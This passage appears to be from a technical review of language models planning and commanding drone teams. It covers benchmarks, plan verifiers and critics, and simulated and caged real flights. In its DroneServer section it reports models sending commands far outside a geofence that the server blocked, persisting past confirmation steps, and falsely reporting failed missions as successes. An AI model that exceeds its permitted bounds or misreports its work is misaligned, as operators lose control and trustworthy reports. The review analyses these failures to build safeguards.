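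All the models named so far are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026, several by about a year. The newest models appear to have no published scores on these multi-drone missions. They would very likely raise the overall pass rate, since ReAct improved so much when only the model changed. Their effect is harder to predict on coordination tasks, nearly half of which deepseek-v4-pro still failed with the better agent.

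### High scores without a flight

Some drone benchmarks report much higher figures because they measure something easier than completing a mission. *UAVBench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2025) used language models to write 50,000 flight scenarios and 50,000 multiple-choice questions based on them. One of the ten question types concerns coordination between drones. Qwen3 235B scored highest of 32 models on that type, with 76.5%, and GPT-5 Chat scored 72%.

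These scores may overstate planning ability, because recognising the best of several options is easier than producing an assignment for ten drones. For some models, though, they almost certainly understate it, because the test cut every answer off after 16 tokens, or about a dozen words. That left no room for a model to reason before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50.5% on the coordination questions, well below its smaller relative Claude Haiku 4.5 at 68%. Random guesses among four options would score about 25%, but Nemotron Nano 9B scored 0.5%, most likely because it rarely got as far as naming an option.

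*α³-Bench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026), a later benchmark from the same three researchers, comes closer to testing a mission, but only in writing. Each model writes a complete flight as a structured conversation of 8 to 12 turns between a drone and its supervisor, including tool calls, messages to other drones and a final state. The network connection varies during the flight, and a good answer adapts to it, for example by postponing a camera upload when the link is poor. The overall score combines task outcome, compliance with safety rules, correct tool use, conversation quality, response to network trouble, and efficiency.

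On task outcome, 13 of the 16 models in the main results scored a perfect 1.0, and none scored below 0.97. The score measures whether the written episode completes its mission, and it leaves out invalid files, so a high score doesn't show that a model can fly the missions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 1.0 although 48% of its attempts never produced a valid file, even with up to three tries each. A separate adjustment for such failures lowered its overall score to 0.17. The messages between drones also test teamwork only weakly, because the other drones always cooperate and reply according to preset rules.

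*α³-Bench* can show whether a model reliably produces well-formed output and respects written limits. The safety score starts at 1 and loses 0.5 for entering a no-fly zone or coming too close to another drone, and 0.25 for breaking an altitude limit or draining the battery below 5%. Qwen3-Max kept a perfect score. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.88, which means it sometimes broke these rules.

In a newer benchmark, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), the model sees through a simulated drone's camera and has to find a target and declare that it has arrived. With several drones, an episode succeeds as soon as one of them declares arrival close enough to the target, with the target in view. The team can therefore pass even if the other drones contribute nothing. This rule suits a search for one object, but it does not measure how well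 the drones divided the work.

### Losing a drone or chasing a moving target

Replanning is one of the main arguments for using a language model, but few studies have tested it with drone teams. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Iannoli and colleagues report a test in which a drone is lost, and Iannoli's team gave every run the same starting conditions and fine weather. MultiUAV-Plat allows targets to move, but its published results do not separate moving targets from fixed ones.

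Such tests are routine for conventional planners. In *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions*, Giacomossi, Haglund and colleagues (2026) simulated eight drones searching an eight-by-eight grid, some of which failed at random. The drones bid for sectors, mainly according to distance, and when one dropped out, the others bid for its remaining sectors. When a quarter of the drones failed, 93% of the missions still succeeded.

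*Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints* (2025) describes a case in which drone one is destroyed 50 seconds into the mission with two tasks unfinished. The planner gives both tasks to drone two. It inserts them where they fit into drone two's route instead of adding them to the end, which changes the order of its existing tasks.

A language-model version of this test would remove drone three halfway through sector B, then check whether the new plan covers the unsearched half, avoids searching the finished half again and returns every other drone home. The 93% is not a benchmark for such a test, because the auction started with a predefined grid of sectors and had no instructions to interpret. It does show that a lost drone's work can be reassigned without a language model. Han and colleagues suggest using the model to help explain bids and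 replanning decisions, while the auction or a similar protocol still assigns each task to a drone.

The closest thing to a replanning test with language models is *RALLY* (2025), by Wang, Li and colleagues. Eight drones have to gather in groups of three or more over target areas while an enemy chases the nearest group. Each drone's language model proposes an area, the drone exchanges proposals with its neighbours, and the model uses theirs to choose again. This happens every 50 steps of a 1,000-step simulation, so the swarm revises its plan about 20 times. The enemy keeps moving and new target areas replace those the drones have covered, but no drone drops out.

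### Against a conventional planner on the same task

*RALLY* is also one of the few studies to compare language models with another kind of planner on the same multi-drone task. Wang and colleagues tested their system against two other language-model planners and CIHRL, a controller that learned by trial and error in simulation and contains no language model. Over 30 test episodes, *RALLY* earned the highest average reward, and its reward varied the least. The other two language-model planners also beat CIHRL, one of them only slightly.

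The difference grew with the size of the swarm. Wang and colleagues increased the team from 8 drones to 9, 10 and 11 without retraining CIHRL. It kept forming the groups it had learned in training, and its performance fell substantially. *RALLY* kept its score because its prompt includes the maximum group size, which the model can take into account. This supports the claim that language models adapt to new conditions without retraining, at least when the change is modest.

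This comparison doesn't show how many missions the drones completed, because the reward combines points for formation, navigation and coverage with heavy penalties for collisions and for being caught. *RALLY* also relies on a separately trained network to decide whether each drone acts as commander, coordinator or executor. When Wang and colleagues gave every drone the same role, the system earned its lowest average reward. The language models are also old by now, with GPT-4o supplying examples to train the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Most importantly for task allocation, the comparison included CIHRL, a learned controller from the same research group, but no auction or exact optimiser.

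The planning-competition tasks described earlier did allow a direct comparison with classical planners, but each task came with a complete formal description, which a drone operator's request lacks.

That difference makes a fair test hard to design. A conventional allocator cannot read "photograph every target near the river", so a person or a language model must first turn the sentence into a list of targets and limits. If a person does this, the allocator skips the part of the job that language models are good at, while using a language model means testing a combination of the two. Running both versions on MultiUAV-Plat, with the same restricted view of the world, would show how many failures come from misunderstanding the request and how many from assigning the wrong drone. Zhang and colleagues compare language-model agents only with each other, so it is unknown whether a conventional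 allocator would have done better in the target-assignment sessions.

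## How is a plan checked before it reaches flight control?

Software can find many of these faults before take-off without interpreting the operator's sentence. It can check a list to see whether drone three has a thermal camera, and calculate whether the battery will last. A checker that finds a fault can correct the plan, reject it, or return it to the language model with an error message and allow a limited number of new attempts.

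Checks that need little computation usually come first, so that a plan with an error as simple as a missing bracket is rejected before it is simulated. *AURORA* (2026), a system that turns written requests into joint simulations of drones and road vehicles, checks data types, ranges and units before it examines whole trajectories. For a drone team, a sensible order is format, names, sensors, energy, assignment, airspace and timed paths.

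### A faulty plan for three drones

Suppose three drones, A, B and C, have to survey three sectors, one drone per sector. All fly at 10 metres per second, but only A and B carry thermal cameras. Usable endurance, the flight time left after setting aside a reserve, is 900 seconds each for A and C and 1,080 seconds for B.

| Sector | Camera | Distance from base | Flight out and back | Survey | Total |
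|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thermal | 2,400 m | 480 s | 480 s | 960 s |
| 2 | Thermal | 1,500 m | 300 s | 400 s | 700 s |
| 3 | Any | 1,000 m | 200 s | 300 s | 500 s |

The model proposes A for sector 1, and both B and C for sector 2.

The format check needs only the definition of the allowed actions and fields, and this plan passes. If a plan fails this check, a new attempt often succeeds because a parser can report exactly where the error is. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) returns that location to the model that wrote the drone program. Every corrected program then restarts at the first check, since fixing one fault can introduce another.

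The next check compares the names in the plan with current lists of drones, targets and commands. Every name in this plan is listed, so it passes again. If a name were missing from the lists, the checker should reject the plan or ask for another. Replacing the unknown name with the closest match could send a drone to a real place that nobody asked for, as happened with the rooftop helipad.

Designers can also make models less likely to invent places. In *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning*, Khatana, Song and colleagues (2026) gave their models a road map in two forms. The models sometimes produced waypoints off the map when given raw coordinates, but consistently produced valid routes when given a list of each point's neighbours.

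The sensor check needs an inventory of each drone's equipment. It rejects the plan because C has no thermal camera and so cannot survey sector 2. The only remedy is to assign a different drone. The result depends on how the designers write the rule. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems*, require the robots on a task to have the necessary capabilities together. Under that rule, B and C would pass as a pair because B has the camera, although C would contribute nothing.

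For the energy check, the software needs each drone's remaining charge, the distances, the speed and the reserve. Tang and colleagues apply this rule to every robot:

energy to travel + energy for the task + reserve ≤ energy remaining

The example uses the same calculation, with seconds as the unit. A needs 960 seconds and has 900 after the reserve is subtracted, so the checker rejects its assignment.

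The result depends on how accurate the estimates are. Suppose a wind of 5 metres per second blows along the route to sector 1. A drone with an airspeed of 10 metres per second then covers the ground at 5 metres per second one way and 15 the other. The round trip takes 640 seconds instead of 480, and the whole job takes 1,120 seconds, which is more than even B can manage. Tang and colleagues allow for such uncertainty by adding a margin to the average travel cost, and the margin grows with the spread of the estimate.

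The assignment check looks for gaps and duplicates. It needs the list of requested sectors and the assignment table x_ij described earlier. For each sector j, the entries for all drones i must add up to one:

Σ_i x_ij = 1

Here the sums are 1, 2 and 0. They total 3, so a checker that only compared the number of assignments with the number of sectors would miss both faults. A conventional allocator can correct the faults, or the model can try again. The check also depends on a correct list of sectors. If the model dropped sector 3 when it first interpreted the request, every sum could be correct and the sector would still go unsearched.

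An airspace check must compare the whole route with the geofences, height limits and obstacles, because a straight line between two permitted waypoints can cross a forbidden zone. *AURORA* compares drone routes with a grid of obstacle heights and corrects bad waypoints or segments before the run. Ramos Silva and Burke put a safety layer between the model and the autopilot to block forbidden commands. The autopilot also checks the mission itself, on upload and again before starting it, according to PX4's *Mission Mode (Multicopter)*. If any item conflicts with a geofence, the mission cannot start and the vehicle switches to Hold mode. If the first waypoint is too far from home, the operator gets a warning but can still start the mission. Each autopilot has only its own aircraft's mission, so none of the three autopilots would detect that sector 3 was missing.

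The last check needs the planned position of every drone at every moment. If sectors 1 and 2 lie in the same direction, two drones that took off together and flew at the same height would share the first 1,500 metres of the route. Launching the second five seconds later would put 50 metres between them, and a simple scheduler can make that correction without the language model.

The checker also has to compare positions often enough. Two of these drones flying head-on approach each other at 20 metres per second, so they are less than 5 metres apart for only half a second. A checker that compared their positions once a second could miss the encounter.

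### The one assignment that works

The plan has four faults: drone A has too little battery, drone C lacks the camera it needs, sector 2 has two drones and sector 3 has none. Moving C to sector 3 fixes all but the battery fault, and then swapping A and B fixes that. If the checker stopped at the first fault, the model would probably need two rounds to fix the plan, so it helps to report all the faults together.

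Sector 1 takes 960 seconds, which is more than A or C has, so B must take it. Sector 2 needs a thermal camera, and A is the only remaining drone with one. It needs 700 of its 900 seconds. That leaves sector 3 for C, which needs 500 of its 900 seconds. Each step allowed only one choice, so this is the only feasible assignment of the six possible one-to-one assignments.

A short program could find a feasible assignment by trying all six with the data the checker used to reject the plan, and the allocation algorithms described earlier can handle larger teams. Asking the language model again makes sense if it misread the request, or if no assignment is feasible and somebody has to decide what to give up. For a simple allocation fault, asking again is slower than running the program and may produce another bad plan.

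### Correcting heights and rejecting positions

*PEACE*, the single-drone system that writes its whole plan in one model call, uses all three responses. A plan that breaks the typed format either fails outright or leads to a new attempt. A separate safety layer then tests every motion command before it reaches the autopilot. If the commanded height is outside the permitted band, the layer clamps it to the nearest permitted value. If the position is outside the geofence, the layer aborts the command and reports the failure. The model may then replan a limited number of times, using fresh data about the drone and its surroundings.

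The height limit and the fence should be treated differently because a drone at the wrong height can move to the nearest legal height and still be above the right spot. Moving a waypoint back inside the fence would send the drone somewhere else.

Clamping can still spoil a mission. Suppose a plan sets a survey height of 80 metres and the layer reduces it to 50. The camera then covers a strip only five-eighths as wide, so flight lines spaced for 80 metres could leave gaps between the photographs. A system that clamps a height should therefore recompute the survey, or at least tell the operator.

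The safety test uses only geometry, so engineers can verify it without knowing anything about the language model. The evidence that the whole system works is much weaker. *PEACE* reports preliminary tests of 108 prompts, including eight deliberate safety violations, on one simulated PX4 drone, and gives no success rates. The layer also checks only height and horizontal position, and it would not have caught any of the four faults in the three-drone plan.

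### Returning conflicts to the planners

A geofence test can check each drone separately, but a collision test has to compare plans, because two plans that are each safe alone may still conflict. Khatana and colleagues give each robot its own language model, which chooses the order of the robot's stops. A conventional path planner turns each list of stops into a route, and a geometric verifier compares the positions of every pair of robots over time. If two robots come too close, the verifier sends one of their models a report of which robot is involved, when and where the conflict occurs, and how small the gap becomes. That model replans while the other robot keeps its route, and the process repeats until the verifier finds no conflict.

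This gives the model information that is hard for it to infer from text. The models also don't have to negotiate by exchanging messages, which would add delay and more chances for error.

Khatana and colleagues tested the idea with two cars in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each car had to visit two, five or nine targets and return to its start, and a run failed if the cars came within 7 metres of each other. With few targets, a single model planning for both cars was faster than two models that had to resolve conflicts afterwards. With more targets, the gap narrowed and it became harder to finish without a collision.

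The method then worked with two simulated Crazyflies, which are palm-sized quadcopters. The hardware test used only one drone, which followed a checked route around obstacles, so it didn't show whether the verifier could keep two real drones apart. Khatana and colleagues also don't report how the separate planners performed without the verifier, so the verifier's contribution is hard to measure.

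They describe no limit on the number of rounds. A language model may never find a conflict-free route, even when one exists, so a working system would need a limit and a fallback for when it is reached. The system could also try delaying one drone before asking for a new route.

### One record for the whole team

A proposal can become invalid a few seconds after a model writes it. For example, two planners may both find that sector 2 is free and each assign a drone to it. Tang and colleagues address this with a shared record of the tasks, the robots' states, the resources in use and any temporary restrictions. A language model, an optimiser or a set of rules can propose a change, but fixed software must check it before it enters the record.

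The software checks whether earlier tasks are complete, whether the robots have the right capabilities and enough energy, whether the timing works, whether another robot has already reserved a resource, and whether a repair interferes with work it should leave alone. It then enters either the whole change in the record or none of it. In the example, once B had reserved sector 2, a proposal to send C there separately would fail.

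The last of the six tests matters most after a breakdown. If drone three fails, the new plan has to cover its sector, but there may be no reason to interrupt drone one halfway through another sector. Tang and colleagues therefore allow a repair to change only the tasks connected to the failure. If this produces no valid repair, a conventional optimiser looks for one within the same limits. If that fails too, the system marks the affected work as blocked or postpones it.

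They tested the design in simulated factories and on simulated construction sites. One set of tests had 30 construction missions, each with 12 robots and about 200 tasks:

| Version | Tasks completed after safety audit | Invalid commitments per mission | Disruptions to other work per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92% | 0 | 0 |
| Without the verifier | 90% | 27 | Not reported |
| Replanning everything after a fault | 62% | 21 | 152 |

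The verifier hardly changed the amount of work completed. Its main effect was to prevent invalid commitments. The audit found none, but this is partly because it looks for the same kinds of violation that the verifier blocks. The advantage of limited repairs is more convincing, since replanning everything disrupted much work unrelated to the fault.

None of the robots were drones, and Tang and colleagues do not say that a language model produced the proposals, so the results concern checking flawed proposals in general. Their guarantee also assumes that the record never overstates a robot's capabilities. If the record listed drone A's endurance as 1,000 seconds when it was really 900, the system would approve the 960-second trip to sector 1.

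### Checking the order of events

Small language models are particularly bad at putting steps in order. *VerifyLLM* (2025) examined plans by five models with at most 3 billion parameters and found an average of 14 to 18 ordering mistakes per plan. Much larger models do better, but the drone–rover tests showed that their plans can still send the rover off before the drone has found the victim.

Linear temporal logic is a notation for rules about order. Unlike the signal temporal logic described earlier, its basic form has no times in seconds. The rule for the rover could be:

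(¬roverLeaves) U victimFound

The symbol ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the rover must not leave until the drone has found the victim. In the standard definition, U also requires the drone to find the victim eventually, so a plan for a search that might find nobody would fail the check even if the rover correctly stayed put. Whoever writes the formula has to decide whether the operator wants that.

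SPIN is a model checker, a program that explores every state a plan can reach and looks for one that breaks the rule. A simulation follows one course of events, but SPIN follows both branches of every "if". Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, used it to check plans for a farm robot. One request was to drive to the northernmost tree and measure the temperature. Below 30 °C, the robot should measure carbon dioxide, and otherwise it should take a thermal picture. With shorter names, the formula is:

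move ∧ X(readTemp ∧ X((temp < 30 ∧ X readCO2) ∨ (temp ≥ 30 ∧ X takePicture)))

X means "in the next step", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". If the plan took a picture in both branches, a test on a hot day would not reveal the mistake, but SPIN would find it in the cold branch.

Zuzuárregui and Carpin used a language model to write the temporal logic formula for checking each plan, because farmers don't usually write temporal logic. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the plan and another wrote the formula from the same request. The two copies shared only the number of tasks they had found, because sharing more biased them towards each other's interpretation of the request. Other software then generated sample sequences of events allowed by the formula, and GPT-5, from a different company, judged whether they matched the request. SPIN compared the plan with the formula only after GPT-5 had approved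 the samples. The whole process allowed ten retries per mission.

The system attempted each of 14 missions five times and succeeded in 63 of the 70 attempts. GPT-5 rejected the formula or SPIN rejected the plan 16 times, and the system resolved ten of these conflicts. Vague wording caused most of the failures. One mission with nested conditions succeeded every time when the request gave explicit numbers, but only twice in five attempts when the request used terms such as "low" instead.

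The method also missed a simple error of size. A farmer asked for a row 300 feet long in a field measuring about 285 by 275 feet, and the model planned the row even though it had the dimensions. An ordinary geofence check would have caught the error, but the formula covered only the sequence of actions. A request for 300 feet of long beans, apparently the same mission, counted as a success all five times.

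All these tests used one simulated ground robot. The logic is not limited to single robots, and *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) translates requests for a whole team into similar formulas. SPIN can prove only that the plan satisfies the formula. A language model still checks whether the formula matches what the operator meant, unless a person reads the samples.

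### Language models as critics

Some requirements are hard to express as a formula. In *LEVIOSA*, Aikins, Dao and colleagues (2024) asked language models to plan drone flights in the shape of stars, flowers and other figures. One model wrote a program to produce the waypoints. Other models, the critics, then looked at a plot of the paths and voted on whether it matched the request. If the majority rejected it, another model combined the critics' comments and the first model tried again.

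With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the average success rate was 54.5% without critics, 56% with one and 64% with three. Planning time rose from about 5 seconds without critics to 204 seconds with three. Critics lowered the score on some simple shapes, from 90% to 70% for a triangle, though with only ten attempts per shape that is a difference of two runs. GPT-4o reached 76% with three critics and usually needed fewer rounds. Both models are more than two years old, and current ones would probably do much better.

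A plot of the paths also shows where two routes cross, but not necessarily whether the drones get there at the same time, which a geometric checker can calculate exactly. Aikins and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not guarantee collision avoidance, because each drone's controller doesn't know where the other drones are.

#### Judging a simulated flight

Astu and colleagues combine a language-model critic with stricter checks. Their system first checks the program's syntax and commands, and whether it seems to match the request. It then flies the mission in simulation and, for jobs such as surveys and inspections, asks a language model whether the simulated path was acceptable.

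Simulated flights exposed many faults that were not apparent from the program. Of 293 candidate programs for single-drone missions, 151 passed the first stage, but 103 of those failed later. When Astu and colleagues used only the program checks, the delivery drone flew into a building in eight of ten runs. The commands were valid and the program seemed to do what the user wanted, but the direct route went through the building.

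The critic made mistakes too, accepting three of 12 recorded flights that experts had judged to be bad. It was given the drone's positions and a written description of the surroundings, but had no software to calculate distances or coverage. Twelve flights are too few to estimate its error rate precisely, but Astu and colleagues conclude that the critic cannot assure safety by itself.

Their main result is that checking, with up to 15 attempts, raised the success rate from 34% of runs for a single generation to 88%. A run counted as a success when the system's own checks accepted the program. One of those checks was the fallible critic, so some of the 88% may be bad missions that it wrongly accepted. Three accepted programs flew successfully on a real drone, once each, after an expert had reviewed them.

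#### When critics make the same mistake

Adding more critics helps most if they make different mistakes. Suppose each one accepts a quarter of bad plans. If three critics erred independently, a majority vote would accept about 16% of bad plans (3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 0.16). If they all accepted the same bad plans, it would still accept 25%.

There is good evidence that language models share some of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of automated grading, found correlated errors even between different kinds of judge from different companies. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) describes a web task in which the agent and its verifier both miscounted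 the items in a picture, so the verifier did not catch the mistake. A drone planner and its critic could miscount buildings on an aerial photograph in the same way.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. The errors of three leading models overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. This does not show that the errors were independent. If two judges each got 10% of cases wrong independently, both would be wrong in only about 5% of the cases where at least one was. A critic from another company is probably useful, but designers should not count it as a fully independent check.

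Critics also differ in the kind of mistake they make. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 was almost always right when it flagged a fault in a plan, but it usually missed about a third of the faults. GPT o4-mini caught 90% of the faults in DeepSeek-R1's plans but flagged more valid actions by mistake. For a drone team, a critic that misses fewer faults is usually the safer choice, even if it raises more false alarms, because a false alarm before take-off causes some delay, while a missed fault may destroy an aircraft.

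#### What to leave to code

Older research found that language models were poor judges of their own plans. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes a Blocksworld study in which models accepted many bad plans. According to *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), later work found that self-criticism could make planning worse and that the measured gains came from reliable external verifiers. The case for self-criticism is stronger in planning than in open-ended reasoning, because a model can check what each action requires and work out the resulting state before moving to the next.

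Ordinary code can also check a plan. *SAGE* (2026) replaces the language-model critic with a hand-written, rule-based checker that returns a specific type of error and uses no tokens. Somebody has to write rules for each set of actions, but that is a modest job for a drone team with a dozen permitted commands.

The planner can also write the checks itself. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) had a model divide a problem into parts and write checks for each, in Python where possible and in plain language otherwise. With GPT-4.1 as the planner, the system solved 41% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems, compared with 29% when a general-purpose model did the checking. With two other planning models, it did worse than the general-purpose checker on a question-answering test. None of the experiments involved robots, and in drone planning,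 a planner that leaves a sector out of its plan is also unlikely to write a check for that sector.

Language-model critics are most useful for judging whether a plan matches the operator's intention. The critic in *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) does this for military missions with simulated devices, but it also checks that the commands are valid and that the plan covers every checkpoint. Code can do both of these checks faster and gives the same answer every time.

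Designers must also decide what happens if the critic never approves a plan. Astu and colleagues stop after 15 attempts and refer the mission to a person. Aikins and colleagues stop after ten and use the last set of waypoints, even if the critics have just rejected it. That is acceptable for simulated drones drawing flowers, but a real fleet should not take off on a plan that has failed its checks ten times.

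## What happened when models commanded autopilots and real aircraft?

Ramos Silva and Burke provide the most detailed record of language models commanding autopilots. They flew one aircraft at a time, so their tests cannot show whether a model can divide work among several drones. The tests measure how well a model gets one drone through its part of a mission and how accurately it reports the result, both of which a team planner relies on.

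Most of the flights were software-in-the-loop simulations on ArduPilot or PX4, and a few used real quadcopters in netted cages. Ramos Silva and Burke calculated success rates only from the simulated flights and treated the real ones as demonstrations.

### Treating the model as untrusted

The study's server, DroneServer, sits between the language model and the autopilot. Every tool request must pass a fixed series of checks before it can become a MAVLink command. The checks cover the client's identity and permissions, the request rate, height and speed limits, the geofence, and the aircraft's state. If a request breaks a rule, the server returns an error that identifies the rule and suggests a fix. If the checking code itself fails, the command does not go through.

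DroneServer has its own geofence because the autopilot's may be switched off. When data from the aircraft are missing or out of date, the server still accepts commands to land, hold position or return, but it rejects commands to arm the drone or send it anywhere new.

Leaving out these checks would save almost no time. They took a median of 0.12 milliseconds over 80,551 calls, while the models' median time to decide on their next step ranged from 0.65 to 3.05 seconds.

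Ramos Silva and Burke judged each flight from the server's log and from telemetry, the measurements the aircraft sends back. They recorded the model's closing report separately so they could count how often it was wrong.

### Short missions in simulation

The main tests used eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, counting Grok 4.20 twice because it ran both with and without reasoning. Each model attempted eight missions five times on each autopilot. On the six ordinary missions, such as hovering, flying a square and changing an autopilot setting, the models' success rates ranged from 76% to 100% with ArduPilot and from 60% to 100% with PX4. Eight models reached at least 90% on ArduPilot, and seven on PX4.

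Results on the two autopilots differed most when the model had to upload a complete list of waypoints and have the autopilot fly it. Five models succeeded every time on ArduPilot, but only three did on PX4, where three others never succeeded. A planner that works with one autopilot therefore needs testing again on the other, even though both use MAVLink.

A fixed script with no language model passed all eight missions that it could run. Because the script contained the right commands, this result confirms that the server and simulator could carry them out. It also suggests that a script is the better choice for a flight that never changes.

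The script could not have interpreted a new request. In separate tests, the operator asked for a flight to the nearest hospital, and the model had to find one through Google Maps, fly there and return. Models completed 37 of the 51 scored trials. The server refused every Google Maps destination outside the geofence.

Small models running on a laptop, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, did much worse and typically took 14.5 to 35.3 seconds per decision. The two that finished the whole set could take off, hover and land, and passed the geofence test, but failed all six multi-step missions. Each had only one attempt per mission, so these results are rough, but they matter to a team that has to work without an internet connection.

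#### A flight 50 kilometres outside the boundary

One of the eight missions was to fly the drone 50 kilometres north, far beyond the geofence. In 48 of 110 trials, the model declined and sent no command. In the other 62, it sent the command and the server blocked it, so no aircraft left the permitted zone.

So the server was needed in more than half the trials. But a target 50 kilometres away is easy to catch, and this test doesn't show whether the fence would also catch a route that cuts across a corner of a forbidden area.

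Other trials showed that confirmation steps did not always stop a persistent model, while the fixed bounds on altitude, speed and position held.

Ramos Silva and Burke wrote the safety tests themselves, and no outside team tried to defeat the server. All 29 deliberately difficult cases produced the expected result in simulation, but six of these checked that known faults had stayed fixed. They also changed four scoring or test settings after some of the flights, and each change could only add successes. The effect seems small. For example, accepting an arrival within 20 metres instead of 15 turned three failures into passes.

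### Failed missions that models reported as successes

Across the whole study, including the real flights, 123 of 1,037 scored trials failed. In 62 of those failures, the model reported to the operator that the mission had succeeded. In 30 of those 62, it was repeating a false message from DroneServer.

In the most common failure, which occurred in 20 trials, the model sent the drone to a point and gave the next command without checking that the drone had arrived. The tool returned "success" when the autopilot accepted the command, before the drone had moved. The tool's description explained this and included an instruction to check for arrival, but the model later reported a successful mission in all 20 trials.

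In another 16 trials, a server fault left parts of the route unflown. The server still reported that the mission was complete, and the model repeated this in ten of those trials. Ramos Silva and Burke repeated the affected PX4 trials with the false message corrected, but some drones still armed, climbed and never left the launch point.

Models could also miss a contradiction in their own reports. In one closing message, a model declared the mission complete even though it gave the drone's position as 1,209 metres from the launch point, where the drone should have landed.

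Models did better when the feedback clearly showed what had gone wrong. In the 18 failed trials of this kind, they never falsely claimed success. They also often recovered from errors, completing 46 of 67 trials on ArduPilot and 39 of 74 on PX4 in ordinary missions with at least one rejected or failed call. A specific error message is therefore worth providing, although it doesn't guarantee that the model will find another way to finish.

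The server's tools reported on missions they were not fully tracking, so Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the component holding the mission's state should also report its status. For a drone team, the software that records which ground each drone has covered should determine when a search is finished. A message that drone two has reached its last waypoint does not establish this, because drone two may have skipped a waypoint or another drone may still be searching.

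The component that holds the state can also have faults, as the unflown routes showed. But engineers don't need to run a language model to test whether a program marks a half-searched sector as complete, and testing every report a model might write is much harder.

### Ten seconds that lasted one or twenty-six

In one simulated mission, the drone was supposed to hover for about ten seconds. Only 26 of 110 hovers were within 2 seconds of that target. The median was 8.3 seconds, and the range was 1.1 to 26.7 seconds. All 110 trials counted as successes because the scoring covered height and landing but not duration.

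The models had no clock and no tool for waiting a set number of seconds. They could only let time pass by making more tool calls, so the length of a hover depended on the number and duration of those calls. The median hover was 1.9 seconds for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 18.1 seconds for Claude Opus 5. In nine cases, a model announced a ten-second wait but ordered the next action in the same message.

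None of the nine hovers on real aircraft came within 2 seconds of the requested time either. In one, the prompt specified five seconds and included an instruction to keep reading telemetry until that time had passed, but the drone hovered for 41.3 seconds. Instructions like this can ensure a minimum wait but not a maximum. In the real flights, models met all five minimum times that came with an instruction to keep checking, but missed both deadlines.

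This is a bigger problem for a team than for a single drone. In the three-drone example earlier, launching two drones five seconds apart kept them 50 metres apart on a shared route. If that gap shrank to 1.1 seconds, as long as the shortest hover in these tests, they would be only 11 metres apart. Fixed software should therefore time the launches. Ramos Silva and Burke plan to add a timestamp to each telemetry reply and a tool that waits for a chosen time.

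### Long missions and lost connections

In the long mission, the model had to monitor a sixteen-waypoint survey from start to finish. Nine models tried it once each in simulation, and three passed. Nine trials are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result is much worse than on the short missions.

DroneServer can also run a long mission itself, using the waypoint upload described earlier. It keeps a record of the flight that another program can read later. In one simulated flight of 37.8 minutes, the controlling program was absent for four minutes, and the drone still completed all 19 items on its mission list. In a second, better-documented flight, Ramos Silva and Burke shut down the controlling program partway through. The drone reached four more items with nothing connected to the server, then finished the survey and landed.

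Both flights show that a mission can continue without whatever started it, because the waypoints are already on the autopilot. A script controlled both flights, so they don't show that a language model can manage a long mission. No model revises the plan during such a flight, so if a drone in a team broke down, the others would finish their own routes and leave its sector unsearched unless other software intervened.

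### One real drone in a cage

Ramos Silva and Burke then connected the same server to real quadcopters. They had three of the same basic design, two running ArduPilot and one running PX4. Most of the flights took place in August 2026 in an outdoor netted cage about 6 metres across. On the main flight day, the server limited the drone to a height of 3 metres and a speed of 2 metres per second, with its geofence just inside the net. A safety pilot could take over by radio at any time.

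Of 27 scored flights, 25 succeeded, but this can't be treated as a success rate because the flights were short demonstrations and the total leaves out eight other attempts from the PX4 flight day.

In one task, the model had to roll an imaginary die to choose a direction, move the drone exactly one metre that way and land. Models from five companies each completed it on both an ArduPilot and a PX4 drone, with 20 attempts needed across the ten combinations. A sixth model, DeepSeek v4-pro, succeeded on its fifth attempt. In an earlier attempt, it chose the right move, but the drone had a heat problem and had come down by itself 0.67 seconds before the command arrived.

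The geofence also worked in flight. When a model sent a target 30 metres outside it, the server rejected the command, and the drone held its position and later landed normally.

The real flights exposed a fault that a simulator could easily miss. Nearby electronics heated the pressure sensor on the ArduPilot drone, and air from the propellers cooled it at take-off. The autopilot interpreted the change as a climb and made the drone descend, while the reported height stayed steady. Neither the model nor the safety checks could detect the error, and judging success from telemetry would not reveal it either. An independent height measurement would be a sensible addition for flights outside the cage.

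After Ramos Silva and Burke changed the prompt to state that the aircraft was real, one model added a health check before take-off that it had left out in simulation. This is weak evidence that models may behave differently when they are told an aircraft is real.

### Several real drones

Hardware tests are rare even for single drones. Ramos Silva and Burke reviewed 22 earlier systems and counted 59 pairings of a system with a family of language models. Only nine of these pairings were used to fly a real aircraft.

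Three studies give details about flying several drones. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, which calls its benchmark DroneCATS, had a language model direct two drones in a search. Li and Zhou (2025), in *LLM-Flock*, used language models to arrange drones in formations. Schuck, Dahanaggamaarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *SwarmGPT*, used a language model to choreograph drone shows.

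| Study | Real drones | Setting | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroneCATS | 2 DJI Tellos | Indoors | Moves of at most 1.5 metres, a time limit and a human observer |
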